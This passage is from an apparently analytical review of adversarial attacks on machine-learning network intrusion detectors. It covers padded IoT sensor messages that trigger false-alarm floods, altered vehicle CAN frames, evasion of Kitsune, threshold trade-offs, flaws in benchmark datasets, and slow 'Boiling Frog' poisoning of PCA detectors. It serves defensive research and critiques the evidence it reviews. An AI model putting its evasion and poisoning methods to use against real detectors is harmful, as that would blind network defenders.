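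In the test, one computer acted as the compromised sensor and another as the server. They exchanged 167,121 packets over 11 hours and 29 minutes, of which 83,016 were altered sensor messages. Harmless padding changed length-related and categorical features but left the readings intact. The server accepted the messages. Ahsan and Liu then converted the captured traffic into the 61 features in their classifiers' training dataset.

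That dataset is Edge-IIoTset, a widely used collection of industrial traffic with 14 types of attack. The four classifiers are public neural networks that other researchers had trained on it. All of them combine convolutional layers, which pick up local patterns among the features, with recurrent layers, which process values in sequence. On unaltered sensor messages from the dataset, all four were 100% accurate, partly because Ahsan and Liu left out public classifiers that did worse on these messages. They also wrote to the researchers behind 15 papers whose classifiers weren't public and got no reply.

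The table gives the share of the 83,016 altered messages that each classifier flagged. The last column gives the share of those false alarms that the classifier assigned a probability above 0.9.

| Classifier | Features used | Messages flagged | Main labels given | Confident errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCNNBiLSTM | 46 | 80.19% | Malicious file upload (all) | 95% |
| CNN-LSTM-GRU | 49 | 100% | Password attack (55%), vulnerability scan (42%) | 8% |
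| SF-CNN-LSTM | 46 | 100% | Malicious file upload (84%) | 91% |
| Hybrid CNN-LSTM | 18 | 100% | Vulnerability scan (99%) | 94% |

Three of the classifiers were usually confident in their mistakes, so suppressing low-confidence alerts would have removed few of them. The Hybrid CNN-LSTM uses no MQTT features, yet it flagged every message. Padding a message also changes TCP-level values, such as the data length and the checksum, which is used to detect transmission errors. elShehaby and Matrawy warned that such side effects could help or hurt an attacker, and here they seem to have helped.

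Even the lowest of these success rates, 80%, would be enough for a flood. Producing the 9,000 extra false alarms a day in the earlier example would take about 11,200 messages, if each message counts as one flow, and the test setup sent that many in roughly an hour and a half. The messages would all come from one device, though, which would help analysts trace them. Ahsan and Liu simulated adding such alerts to a queue of real ones and found long delays. They also retrained the classifiers on the altered messages, with mixed results.

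### Why did confident classifiers change their minds?

About 20% of the harmless packets in Edge-IIoTset use MQTT, but none of the 14 attack types do. During training, then, the usual signs of an MQTT message always meant that a packet was harmless. Ahsan and Liu measured how strongly a classifier held to this with the margin, the gap between its score for "harmless" and its highest score for any attack:

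$$m(x) = z_{\text{harmless}}(x) - \max_{j \ne \text{harmless}} z_j(x)$$

Here $z_j(x)$ is the raw score for class $j$, before the model converts its scores into probabilities. After conversion, the most likely attack class is $e^{m}$ times less probable than "harmless". The unaltered messages had margins of about 120 to 124, so each attack type had a probability below $10^{-52}$.

The margins alone don't support Ahsan and Liu's conclusion that the messages lie far from the decision boundary and should withstand small changes. If the margin can fall by at most $L$ for each unit of change in the features, flipping the label of a message with margin $m$ takes a change of at least $m/L$. When $L$ is large, even a margin of 120 can disappear over a short distance. The margins also describe messages like those in the training data, and nothing in the training determined how the model should score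 much longer ones.

The padding also moved the messages further than their harmless appearance suggests. Ahsan and Liu compared the altered messages and five real attack classes with the original MQTT messages:

| Distance from the original messages | Altered messages | Real attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Mean Euclidean distance | 21.99 | 3.93 to 4.25 |
| Mean Mahalanobis distance | 21,992 | 3,909 to 4,232 |
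| Kullback–Leibler divergence | 0.62 | 0.015 to 0.020 |

Euclidean distance is the ordinary straight-line distance between two sets of feature values. Mahalanobis distance also takes account of how the original messages vary:

$$d_M(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu)}$$

where $\mu$ is the average original message and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. The same deviation counts for more in a direction in which the originals hardly differ. Kullback–Leibler divergence compares whole distributions of values, and is zero when they are identical.

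By all three measures, the altered messages were much further from the originals than real attacks were. However, the Euclidean and Mahalanobis distances are probably not independent evidence, because each Mahalanobis figure is within 1% of 1,000 times the Euclidean one. This would happen if the originals barely varied and the software added a small constant to $\Sigma$ to make it invertible, because the formula would then multiply the Euclidean distance by a fixed number.

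The altered messages could be far from the originals without resembling attacks. Ahsan and Liu also computed cosine similarity, which measures how closely two sets of feature values point in the same direction and is 1 when the directions match. It was 0.40 between altered and original messages, but only 0.05 to 0.08 between altered messages and the attack classes. By this measure, a padded sensor message still looked much more like a sensor message than an attack.

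The table of results also suggests that the messages fell in a part of the feature space with little training data, where each classifier had extended a different attack region. The DCNNBiLSTM applied the file-upload label to every message it flagged, while the Hybrid CNN-LSTM labelled nearly all of the same messages as vulnerability scans. If the messages closely resembled one type of attack, the classifiers should have agreed more often.

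### The view from latent space

Ahsan and Liu examined where the altered messages ended up inside the DCNNBiLSTM, the most resistant of the four models. They took a layer that represents each packet as 16 numbers and plotted this latent space in two dimensions with t-SNE, which is designed to keep neighbouring points together, and with UMAP, which preserves more of the overall arrangement.

The t-SNE plot shows the classes as separate clusters and gives no clear reason for the errors. In a UMAP plot based on Euclidean distance, both the original and the altered messages overlap with file-upload attacks, even though the classifier labels the originals correctly. Only a UMAP plot based on Mahalanobis distance shows a pattern that would explain the result, with the altered messages partly overlapping the file-upload attacks and the originals in their own cluster.

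Reducing 16 dimensions to two distorts the distances between points, so points that overlap in a plot may be far apart in the layer itself. A plot chosen because it matches the classifier's behaviour is also weak evidence for an explanation of that behaviour. Measuring the distances between the altered messages and each attack class in all 16 dimensions would be more convincing than any of the three plots.

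Ahsan and Liu also reduced the data to two dimensions and fitted a logistic regression to draw a decision boundary. The altered messages lie deep in the attack region and the originals lie close to the boundary, which Ahsan and Liu suggest may help explain the attack. But this boundary belongs to the logistic regression, a much simpler model than the classifier. The classifier's margins of 120 or more suggest that the originals are far from its own boundary.

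The DCNNBiLSTM labelled 80% of the messages as file uploads, but the plots don't show how close these messages are to real file uploads within the model's file-upload region.

The feature-importance results are more informative. They come from SHAP, which estimates how much each feature contributes to a prediction by averaging the effect of adding it to different combinations of the others. For the DCNNBiLSTM, the MQTT message length contributed most to the wrong labels, with high values pushing messages towards "attack", and the checksum also contributed. The message's topic, a categorical feature, had no measurable effect, so this classifier's errors seem to have depended mostly on length. Length features and the checksum were also prominent in the other three classifiers.

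Message length can be a reasonable clue that traffic is malicious, since some attacks send unusually long messages. But a checksum depends on every byte in the packet and is almost unrelated to the sender's intentions, so a classifier that relies on it has probably learned a peculiarity of its training data.

### A flaw in the training data

Galal (2026), in *Provenance, Not Behaviour*, found a more serious peculiarity in Edge-IIoTset while checking the dataset before using it. The dataset's makers processed the harmless and malicious traffic separately. When a packet lacked a certain field, one process wrote "0" and the other wrote "0.0", so in four columns "0" appears only in harmless rows and "0.0" only in attack rows. Any one of these columns is enough to tell harmless from malicious traffic with 100% accuracy, and three of the four describe MQTT.

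The dataset comes with instructions to treat these columns as categories, which keeps the two spellings distinct. Galal trained six standard models this way and tested each on 15 splits of the data. Five scored perfectly on every split, including naive Bayes, which is too simple a method to solve the real problem that well. After he removed the spelling difference, the best model had a macro-F1 of 0.95 (the average over the two classes of a score that combines precision and recall), and naive Bayes dropped to 0.70.

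Three of Ahsan and Liu's four classifiers use the affected MQTT columns, and all four convert categories in ways that preserve the flaw. Their perfect scores on unaltered messages may therefore come partly from how a zero is written. The flaw could also explain the attack's results. The altered messages came from a new capture, so their rows may have lacked the mark that identified harmless traffic in the dataset, and the classifiers might have flagged them even without padding.

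Ahsan and Liu kept the features and data types the same as in the dataset, but that doesn't guarantee the same spelling. They could have settled the matter by sending unpadded messages between the same two computers and counting how many the classifiers flagged, but they don't report such a control. The Hybrid CNN-LSTM flagged everything without using the MQTT columns, which is some evidence against the spelling explanation. But the test computers could have differed from the dataset's devices in the TCP values that it does use. The messages caused false alarms, but without a control it isn't clear how many the padding caused.

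The test may also cover only one kind of sensor. Galal counted 83,016 rows with a message topic in the larger version of the dataset, and the topic was always temperature and humidity. Ahsan and Liu made exactly the same number of altered messages, probably one from each of those rows. If so, they didn't test messages from the dataset's other sensors.

### Encryption and simple checks

All of the test traffic was unencrypted. Ahsan and Liu left out encryption because it would change the packets too much for three of the classifiers, which need MQTT fields that encryption would hide. Encryption wouldn't necessarily stop the attack, since an observer can usually still see how much data each packet carries. A classifier for encrypted traffic would have to rely on such clues, and as a different model it would need its own test.

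They didn't test input checks either. A temperature reading has a predictable size, so an operator could look for messages that are much too long, or remove meaningless padding before computing the features. The operator could also use outlier rejection, where the system declines to classify anything too far from its training data. These messages would probably have been easy to catch, since they were about five times as far from normal sensor traffic as real attacks were.

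However, outlier detectors don't always catch altered traffic. In *Vulnerability Disclosure through Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on NIDS* (2025), one detector caught only 16% of it, and almost half of what it flagged was harmless. The attack was designed to avoid detection, so the share caught could be much higher for conspicuously padded messages.

If the system sends an alert for every outlier it detects, the attacker still causes a false alarm, just with a different label. An outlier check helps the SOC only if it restores the message to a normal form or groups the outliers so that one analyst can deal with thousands at once.

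### Harmless frames in a car

The other large test of false alarms is *Adversarial Attacks in Intrusion Detection Systems*, by Aloraini and Javed (2024) at Cardiff University. They studied classifiers for the controller area network inside a vehicle, where a false alarm could trigger an unnecessary defensive response while someone is driving. Messages on this network, called frames, are simple, with an identifier, a length and up to eight bytes of data. The network doesn't check who sent them.

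The attacker in this study knew everything about the classifier, whereas the one in the industrial study knew almost nothing. Aloraini and Javed trained a neural network, a decision tree, XGBoost, a random forest and extra trees (a close relative of the random forest) on recordings from a real car. They altered all 14,237,958 harmless frames in the dataset, including those used for training. They changed only the data bytes and kept every value within the range that the car's network allows.

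Three of their four methods follow the gradient of a model's score. The fourth finds a path through a decision tree to an endpoint with a different label, then changes the features that the path depends on. The table gives the highest success rate of any method against each model, at two strengths of alteration.

| Model | False alarms before the attack | Highest success, weaker setting | Highest success, stronger setting |
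|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 914 | 25% | 39% |
| Decision tree | 1 | 43% | 89% |
| Random forest | 0 | 55% | 66% |
| Extra trees | 0 | 75% | 75% |
| XGBoost | 0 | 46% | 49% |

On more than 14 million frames, the decision tree raised one false alarm before the attack and about 12.7 million after it. As with the sensor messages, near-perfect results on ordinary traffic did not predict this. The neural network raised the most false alarms before the attack but was the hardest to fool. Most of the flagged frames were labelled as spoofing or fuzzing attacks, in which an intruder sends forged or random data. Aloraini and Javed attribute this to how closely those attacks resemble normal traffic.

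The choice of method made a large difference. The tree-based method reached 89% against the decision tree but less than 1% against XGBoost. Projected gradient descent, which researchers often regard as the strongest of the three gradient methods, never exceeded 17% and was usually the weakest. This odd result suggests that the rates depend heavily on how the researchers set up each method, so a better search might have found more false alarms.

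These frames were also less clearly harmless. Padding a sensor message doesn't change the reading, but the data bytes in a vehicle frame may represent engine speed or gear position, so changing them can change the frame's meaning. Aloraini and Javed edited recorded data and didn't send the altered frames to a vehicle. *Evaluating False Alarm and Missing Attacks in CAN IDS*, the 2026 vehicle study, acknowledges that its own altered frames might not keep their original meaning.

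That study tested the same five types of model on recordings with more varied attacks, and the models flagged fewer than 2% of the harmless frames its gradient methods had altered. It didn't use the tree-based method, and its models used only the data bytes, so the dataset may not fully explain the difference. But the type of model isn't enough to predict how easily harmless traffic will trigger a false alarm.

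## Can the same attacker hide malicious traffic at the same time?

The sensor and vehicle experiments above altered only harmless traffic. An attacker who wants to get an intrusion past the SOC under cover of false alarms also has to deal with the alerts that the intrusion itself would raise. "Doing both" can mean several things, and the evidence for them differs:

- An attacker can cause either error. Researchers have shown this with real traffic for false alarms and for evasion.
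- An attacker can cause both errors on the same detector. Researchers have shown this too, but by editing recorded data, and in the main study few harmless inputs raised an alarm.
- An attacker can do both in a single campaign against a detector that people are running and adjusting. None of the experiments described here tested that.

### Both errors on one set of detectors

Nirab Hossain and Pablo Moriano measured both false alarms and missed attacks in *Evaluating False Alarm and Missing Attacks in CAN IDS*, the 2026 vehicle study mentioned earlier. They tested the same five types of model as Aloraini and Javed, four based on decision trees and one neural network. Their data came from the ROAD dataset, which contains more than 3.5 hours of traffic from a real car driven on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets a car run in place. They used about 1.5 million harmless frames and 49,663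 malicious ones from six attacks. One attack sent random data, and the others forged particular signals, for example to push the speedometer to its maximum or switch the reversing light on or off.

Each model labels one frame at a time, using only that frame's eight data bytes. On unaltered test frames, the four tree-based models flagged about 0.2% of the harmless frames and missed about 11% of the malicious ones. The neural network flagged fewer than 0.1% of the harmless frames but missed 25% of the malicious ones.

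Hossain and Moriano then used the neural network to work out small changes to the data bytes, and tested the altered frames on all five models. They report two success rates:

$$\text{ASR}_{FP} = \frac{FP_{\text{adv}}}{TN_{\text{adv}} + FP_{\text{adv}}} \qquad \text{ASR}_{FN} = \frac{FN_{\text{adv}}}{TP_{\text{adv}} + FN_{\text{adv}}}$$

The subscript "adv" means the counts cover only altered frames. $\text{ASR}_{FP}$ is the share of altered harmless frames that the model flags, and $\text{ASR}_{FN}$ is the share of altered malicious frames that it misses. Both rates include frames that the model would have got wrong anyway. For example, in the attack that switches the reversing light off, the simplest method gave the tree-based models an $\text{ASR}_{FN}$ of about 44%, but the alteration had almost no effect because the models had already missed about 44% of the unaltered frames.

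A comparison with unaltered frames is therefore more informative. The table gives this comparison for the attack that switches on the reversing light, using the strongest of the three methods and the larger of two limits on the changes.

| Model | Harmless frames flagged, before | After | Malicious frames missed, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.4% | 1.4% | 1.8% | 95.0% |
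| Random forest | 0.4% | 0.5% | 1.7% | 92.7% |
| Extra trees | 0.4% | 0.3% | 1.8% | 50.3% |
| XGBoost | 0.4% | 1.0% | 2.1% | 93.4% |
| Neural network | 0.1% | 0.4% | 11.0% | 45.5% |

The decision tree, XGBoost and the neural network made more of both errors, but by very unequal amounts. Across all six attacks, no model flagged more than 1.8% of the altered harmless frames. At the decision tree's rate of 1.4%, an attacker would have to send about 70 altered frames for each false alarm, which is inefficient compared with the padded sensor messages in the industrial study.

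The number of missed attacks varied more. When the attack forged the speedometer reading, the decision tree, random forest and XGBoost went from missing about 3% of the frames to missing about half, while the neural network's miss rate hardly changed. Hossain and Moriano consider extra trees the most robust model overall. It caught every altered frame in the random-data attack but missed 99.7% of the altered frames that switched the reversing light off.

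Two of the results are weak evidence about robustness. In the attack on the engine temperature reading, the neural network missed every altered frame, but there were only six, and it had also missed all 88 unaltered ones. In an attack that forges several related signals, no model missed an altered frame, because every altered frame broke the format rules and the researchers discarded them all before testing.

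For harmless and malicious frames together, Hossain and Moriano used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which combines all four counts into one score:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

A perfect classifier scores 1, and one that does no better than guessing scores 0. In the case shown in the table, the decision tree's score fell from 0.93 to 0.02. It also fell to 0.12 under the simplest method, although in the separate tests of that method the tree flagged only 0.6% of harmless frames and missed only 1.8% of malicious ones. Those error rates would give a score of about 0.93. Hossain and Moriano don't explain the gap or break the joint score down into false alarms and misses, so the separate tests are better evidence.

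Clements and colleagues had already caused both false alarms and missed attacks on one detector in 2019. All four of their methods always worked in the experiment on Kitsune described earlier. In the opposite experiment, which started from the 1,000 inputs that scored closest to the alarm threshold, two methods always worked, one worked 4% of the time and one never worked. They seem to have swapped the two experiments in their text, so these figures don't show which error is easier to cause.

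### Is an altered attack still an attack?

A missed frame counts as a missed attack only if it still does damage. Hossain and Moriano kept their altered frames within the format that the car's network allows and limited how much each byte could change, but the frames may still have lost their original meaning.

How much this matters depends on what a byte represents. If it holds a speed, a forged reading may still mislead the driver just as much after a small change. If it holds eight on/off switches, the same change could turn off the switch the attacker wanted on, and classifying the frame as harmless would then be correct. Conversely, if the change turns a harmless frame into an unsafe command, flagging it is no longer a false alarm.

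Both success rates may therefore be too high, by an unknown amount. Replaying the altered frames to the car's components and observing the effects would settle this. Researchers who study evasion on computer networks have done something similar.

### Evasion with real traffic

Han, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detectors*, altered the timing of malicious traffic and added packets to it so that its features would resemble those of harmless traffic. The attacker could neither inspect the detector nor see its verdicts. Against Kitsune, the anomaly detector that Clements and colleagues had also attacked, this gave the following evasion rates, as shares of the malicious traffic that Kitsune had originally detected:

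| Malicious traffic | Attacker knows all the features | Attacker knows none of them |
|---|---|---|
| Mirai botnet | 99% | 83% |
| Random-input attack (fuzzing) | 99% | 83% |
| Port scan | 98% | 36% |
| SSDP flood | 79% | 53% |
| Password guessing | 72% | 50% |
| Distributed flood (DDoS) | 56% | 33% |

When the attacker knew the features, the evasion rate exceeded 97% in half of the cases. The rate fell much more for the port scan than for the botnet when the attacker knew none of them. Evasion also depended on which features the model used. When Han and colleagues gave Kitsune's model flow features from CICFlowMeter instead of its own packet features, the botnet's evasion rate fell from 99% to 39%.

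They also checked that the attacks still worked by replaying the original and altered traffic in a simulated network. For example, the botnet's scan still found the same eight open devices. The floods lost some bandwidth and some attacks took longer, but all of them still had their final effect. This is much stronger evidence of evasion than changing values in a table of features and seeing the classifier's label change.

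The evasion rates still depend on Kitsune's alarm threshold. The alterations cut the DDoS traffic's score by more than 99.99% on average, yet 44% of the traffic stayed above the threshold because its original score had been so high. Han and colleagues therefore consider the fall in score a more accurate measure of an attack than the evasion rate. The evasion rate is closer to what matters to a SOC that uses the same threshold.

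More recent results are mixed. In *A Hard-Label Black-Box Evasion Attack against ML-based Malicious Traffic Detection Systems*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a program to make malicious traffic resemble harmless traffic, knowing only whether the detector had blocked each attempt. Across twelve attacks and six detectors, an average of 97% of the altered traffic passed, and the lowest rate for any attack on any detector was 75%. Kitsune was the hardest detector to evade, with 92% passing. Random changes to timing got only 11% to 22% of the traffic through, so the detectors weren't passing everything unfamiliar.

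The attacker in that study needed a detector that blocks traffic automatically, one of the three situations in which Apruzzese and colleagues thought an outsider could see verdicts. The program typically needed 1,000 to 2,000 probes. Liu and colleagues also measured the bandwidth of two of the attacks, both floods, to check whether they kept their force, and it hardly changed.

*Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026) reports much stronger detectors. Zaro set four classifiers to a 1% false-positive rate and altered known attacks, changing only the 42 features that an attacker could plausibly influence. When the changes at most roughly doubled a typical feature, a random forest and XGBoost still caught 99.7% of the altered attacks, and two neural networks caught 91% and 95%. Much larger changes, about fivefold for a typical feature, hardly affected the tree-based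 models but cut the neural networks' detection rates to 19% and 67%.

For the tree-based models, Zaro searched for every possible evasion within the limits instead of only trying attacks. At the smaller limit, he proved that at least 99.8% of the sampled flows could not evade the random forest. He suspects that the trees rely on features outside the attacker's control, such as the victim's replies, but hasn't verified this.

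These changes were still made in feature space, and most of the altered flows were internally inconsistent. In many, for example, the bytes per second no longer equalled the bytes divided by the duration. Correcting such inconsistencies made little difference to the results, but the correction doesn't guarantee that real packets could produce the flows.

Zaro's limits probably explain part of the disagreement with Liu and colleagues, who note that a few added packets can move a flow far in feature space. The limits can't explain all of it, because Zaro's trees also withstood large changes, whereas the random forest in Alatawi's transfer tests missed many more attacks once some were altered. Those two studies used different data and features and allowed different changes, so it isn't clear which difference mattered. Evasion clearly works against some detectors, but a success rate for one doesn't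 apply to another.

An attacker may not need to alter malicious traffic to hide it. When Zaro left a whole type of attack out of the training data, the random forest caught 76% of it on average, XGBoost 40% and the two neural networks about a quarter. An intruder with an unfamiliar attack could get most of it past three of these four classifiers and use altered traffic only to trigger false alarms.

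### How the alert threshold connects the two errors

Raising the alert threshold, the obvious remedy for a flood, also makes evasion easier. Suppose that in the earlier example network, with its 100 attacks a day, an attacker alters 9,000 harmless flows to look more suspicious and 50 of the attacks to look less suspicious. The scores here are invented, and all other harmless flows score below 0.5.

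| Flows | Number | Score | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual but harmless | 1,000 | 0.60 | 1,000 false alerts | No alerts |
| Harmless, altered to raise alarms | 9,000 | 0.70 | 9,000 false alerts | No alerts |
| Attacks, unaltered | 50 | 0.90 | 50 caught | 50 caught |
| Attacks, altered to evade | 50 | 0.65 | 50 caught | 50 missed |

At a threshold of 0.5, the evasion fails, although the 100 real alerts are mixed with 10,000 false ones. Raising the threshold to 0.8 stops the flood but also hides the 50 altered attacks, which get through only because the flood led the SOC to raise the threshold. Any threshold low enough to catch them again also brings back the 9,000 false alerts, because the altered attacks score lower than the altered harmless flows.

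The threshold also determines how far the attacker must shift a score in each attack. Malicious traffic that scores 0.90 has to drop by 0.40 to reach a threshold of 0.5, but by only 0.10 to reach 0.8. A higher threshold also means that harmless traffic needs a larger change to raise a false alarm.

Ordinary test data can hide this trade-off. When Clements and colleagues varied Kitsune's threshold, both error rates stayed almost constant over a wide middle range, presumably because few unaltered inputs scored there. An attacker can create inputs that score in that range, so raising the threshold could let through many altered attacks even if it barely changes the error rates on ordinary test data.

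The threshold also complicates Hossain and Moriano's comparison of models. Their neural network raised few false alarms under attack, which they attribute to greater robustness on harmless frames. But it already favoured the "harmless" label on unaltered frames, with fewer false alarms and more than twice as many misses as the other models, so part of its apparent robustness may come from its threshold. Comparing the models at the same false-positive rate, as Zaro did, would help to separate the two effects.

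If the false alarms in a flood come from one machine, a SOC can isolate that machine or group the alerts instead of raising its threshold. Raising the threshold may not suppress false alarms with confidence scores as high as most of those in the industrial study, unless the threshold is set so high that it also hides many real attacks.

Combining the attacks could also make each of them harder. Liu and colleagues' attacker has to probe the detector without provoking a response, and a flood of alarms during the probing would draw attention to the network. A decoy also has to be noticed, which is the opposite of what Han and colleagues wanted for the packets they added. An attacker could probe first and flood later, or use different machines, but that would take more time and access. The separate success rates therefore can't simply be multiplied to predict how often a combined campaign would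 work.

### What flawed benchmarks do to the numbers

Most of these figures come from a few public datasets with well-known faults. CIC-IDS2017, a week of simulated office traffic and attacks, supplied three of the six kinds of traffic in Han and colleagues' study. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) lists duplicated packets, wrongly assembled flows, inconsistent timestamps and labelling errors among the problems users have reported with it. Other researchers have since released corrected versions, but Zaro, who used one of them, still had to remove more than 380,000 duplicate flows.

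Correcting the labels doesn't fix flaws in how the traffic was simulated. *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) criticises this dataset and its 2018 successor for unrealistically separating attacks from harmless traffic in time, which lets a model do well by learning when the attacks took place.

Flood (2025), in *Enhancing Trust in NIDS*, examined seven popular datasets and found six recurring faults:

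- Attacks vary too little, often because one tool ran with fixed settings.
- A few features reveal the label for reasons unrelated to how the attack works.
- It is unclear what some of the attack labels cover.
- Configuration mistakes reduce an attack to many nearly identical failed connections.
- Network glitches create variety that has nothing to do with the attack.
- Some labels are wrong.

In CIC-IDS2017, every denial-of-service attack requests the same web page. The server's replies have almost exactly the same total size in 97% of the attack flows, and no harmless flow has that total. Flood matched a neural network that uses 100 features by using three simple ones. A classifier trained on this data may have learned to detect attacks by the size of one web page, in which case its robustness depends on whether the attacker can change that size.

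Flood also showed how such a fault can distort an evasion rate. Ryan Sheatsley and colleagues had tested an evasion method on UNSW-NB15, another simulated dataset. It succeeded every time against the model for which it computed the changes, 79% of the time against other neural networks and 17% of the time against a decision tree. Flood evaded every model every time, without access to any of them, by giving a few features of the attacks the values they usually have in harmless traffic. This worked because the simulation had given attacks and harmless traffic different values for these features. Sheatsley and colleagues' method may still be good, but its results on this dataset can't show that.

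These faults can bias the results in different directions. A feature that reveals the label makes evasion look easy if the researcher lets the attacker change it, and nearly impossible otherwise. Near-duplicates across the training and test data make a detector look more reliable than it is. When Zaro trained on earlier traffic and tested on later traffic instead of splitting the flows at random, one neural network's worst detection rate under the smaller changes fell from 91% to 80%, while the tree-based models stayed above 98%.

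ROAD's traffic comes from a real car, and the dataset isn't one of the seven Flood examined. But Hossain and Moriano shuffled the frames before splitting them, so similar frames from the same attack were probably in both the training and test data. Their error counts for individual attacks before alteration also seem to include training frames, because the neural network missed 88 malicious frames in the engine-temperature attack, and the dataset has only 88 for that attack. The models probably performed better before alteration than they would on new traffic, which would exaggerate the increase in missed attacks.

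## What happens when the classifier keeps learning from the traffic it sees?

Networks change as organisations install new software and move services, and attackers change their methods. Researchers call this concept drift, and the operators of adaptive classifiers can keep up with it in several ways:

- In periodic retraining, they train the model again on a schedule, for example every night or every week. elShehaby and Matrawy describe this as simpler and cheaper than the alternatives.
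- In drift-triggered retraining, software monitors the data and starts a new round of training when it detects a change.
- In online learning, the model adjusts after every new flow.
- In retraining on analyst labels, people investigate some of the traffic, and their verdicts become labels for the next version.

Operators can combine these methods. A supervised classifier needs labels for new data, while an anomaly detector can learn from the traffic it accepted as normal.

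Huang and colleagues considered repeated retraining perhaps the most desirable part of learning against an adversary, and the least understood. Retraining can make an attacker's knowledge of the model out of date, but it can also let the attacker strengthen a weak attack over many rounds.

### Retraining against an attacker with old knowledge

elShehaby and Matrawy tested the benefit on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a simulated dataset divided into days. They trained a fully connected neural network, a convolutional neural network and a linear support vector machine (SVM), which separates the classes with a flat boundary. Each day they retrained the models on a random sample of all the traffic so far, so that the models wouldn't forget earlier days.

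The attacker had full access to the models on one day and used their gradients to alter every flow in the test set, both harmless and malicious. elShehaby and Matrawy tested the attack on that day's models, then used the same gradients to attack the models as they stood one and two days later. The retraining data contained no altered flows.

On the first day, the three attack methods cut accuracy from over 99% to between 15% and 84%. A day later, every model's accuracy was back above 90%. The table shows false alarms and missed attacks separately for one of the methods, projected gradient descent. The share of harmless flows flagged is calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall, which imply that half of the test flows were malicious.

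| Model | Error | Before the attack | Same day | One day later | Two days later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network | Attacks missed | 0% | 50% | 10% | 14% |
| | Harmless flows flagged | 0.5% | under 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Convolutional network | Attacks missed | 0% | 8% | 3% | 2% |
| | Harmless flows flagged | 0.6% | 75% | 11% | 4% |
| Linear SVM | Attacks missed | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
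| | Harmless flows flagged | 0.4% | 70% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

The same method mostly caused missed attacks in one neural network and false alarms in the other, while the SVM made both errors. Some damage also remained despite accuracy above 90%, as the convolutional network still flagged 11% of the altered harmless flows a day after the attack. An attacker would have needed about 12,000 altered flows on the first day and just over 80,000 on the second to cause the 9,000 extra false alarms a day in the earlier example network, which makes the attack harder but still possible.

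elShehaby and Matrawy explain the recovery by the way these attacks work. The changes follow the weights of a particular model, and retraining shifts those weights, so the old changes no longer point across the boundary. For the SVM, the weights would have had to change a great deal in one day for the attack to lose all its effect. The researchers show the boundaries moving in two-dimensional plots, but they don't report how far the weights moved.

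The result is also hard to reconcile with Alatawi's transfer experiments, in which changes computed on one model often fooled models of different types. A retrained copy of the same model should be easier to fool than those. Retraining each model on a second sample from the same days would be a useful control. If the old attack failed just as often, the recovery would come mostly from chance differences between training runs, not from new traffic.

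elShehaby and Matrawy chose a very well-informed attacker and a very simple form of retraining, arguing that success under those conditions would be strong evidence for retraining. But the attacker was well informed only on the first day. Someone who could copy the model once might be able to copy it again, and the experiment doesn't include an attacker who refreshes their knowledge. It covers three days of one simulated dataset, with changes made in feature space and no attempt at poisoning. The researchers themselves warn that an update can also make the model vulnerable to an input that it used to handle correctly.

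Retraining should matter less for the blind changes in the attack tree, because they don't depend on the model's gradients. In 2024, Apruzzese, Fass and Pierazzi studied blind padding under drift, with an attacker who knew neither the model nor that the traffic had changed. elShehaby and Matrawy consider this kind of attack the most practical. Ordinary retraining also might not stop Ahsan and Liu's padded sensor messages from raising alarms.

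### Poisoning a little at a time

In 2006, Barreno and colleagues pointed out that a model that keeps learning gives attackers a chance to influence what it learns, and that defenders may find it hard to notice if the attacker works slowly. *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) studied this on a detector for network-wide anomalies such as denial-of-service floods.

The detector measured traffic volume on the links of the Abilene backbone network, which gave it 54 features. It used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the few directions in which the data varied most. It treated variation in these directions as normal and flagged traffic that didn't fit them.

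PCA is vulnerable here because it treats large variation as normal. An attacker who plans to flood a route can first send extra traffic, called chaff, along it in varying amounts. When the operator retrains the detector, the variation on that route becomes part of the normal pattern, and a later flood stands out less. The attacker only adds traffic and doesn't need access to the detector or anyone else's data.

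Huang and colleagues report that the untouched detector missed 3.67% of the floods. After one week of chaff that raised average traffic on the links by 10%, it missed 28%, more than seven times as many. The attacker in that test knew only the current volume on the link where they added the chaff, but 10% of the traffic on a backbone is a lot to add.

The attacker can also add chaff gradually over several weeks. In a simulation of this attack, the operator retrained the detector every week on the previous week's traffic, after removing everything the detector had flagged. The attacker began with a small amount of chaff and increased it each week by 1%, 2%, 5% or 15%. Each version of the detector accepted most of the new chaff because training on the previous week's chaff had already shifted what it classified as normal.

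The researchers called this the Boiling Frog attack, after the folk tale about a frog that doesn't notice its water slowly heating. The share of missed floods rose substantially within a few weeks at the two faster growth rates. The slower rates took many weeks but were less conspicuous. In the group's early results, three weeks of 5% growth gave a 50% chance of evasion. The group's *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors* (2009) reports that slow poisoning needs much less added traffic than a single burst and only moderately more time.

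Removing flagged traffic before retraining didn't prevent this, because the version of the detector that flagged it had already been trained on earlier chaff.

### How far can the attacker push?

A simple detector shows what limits this kind of attack. Suppose it reads one number from each flow and keeps a running mean $m$ of the values it has accepted. It accepts any value up to $m+T$ and flags anything higher. Normal traffic averages 0, and an attacker supplies a share $p$ of the traffic, always with values just under $m+T$.

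The mean stops moving when it equals the average of the traffic coming in:

$$m = (1-p)\cdot 0 + p\,(m+T) \quad\Rightarrow\quad m = \frac{pT}{1-p}$$

With $T = 3$, the results are:

| Attacker's share of traffic | Where the mean settles | Highest value accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 3 |
| 1% | 0.03 | 3.03 |
| 10% | 0.33 | 3.33 |
| 20% | 0.75 | 3.75 |
| 50% | 3 | 6 |

Normal traffic keeps pulling the mean back towards 0, so an attacker who controls a small share of the traffic can move it only slightly, however long the attack lasts. If the detector's memory covers about one day of traffic, an attacker with a 10% share achieves 90% of the possible shift in about two and a half days.

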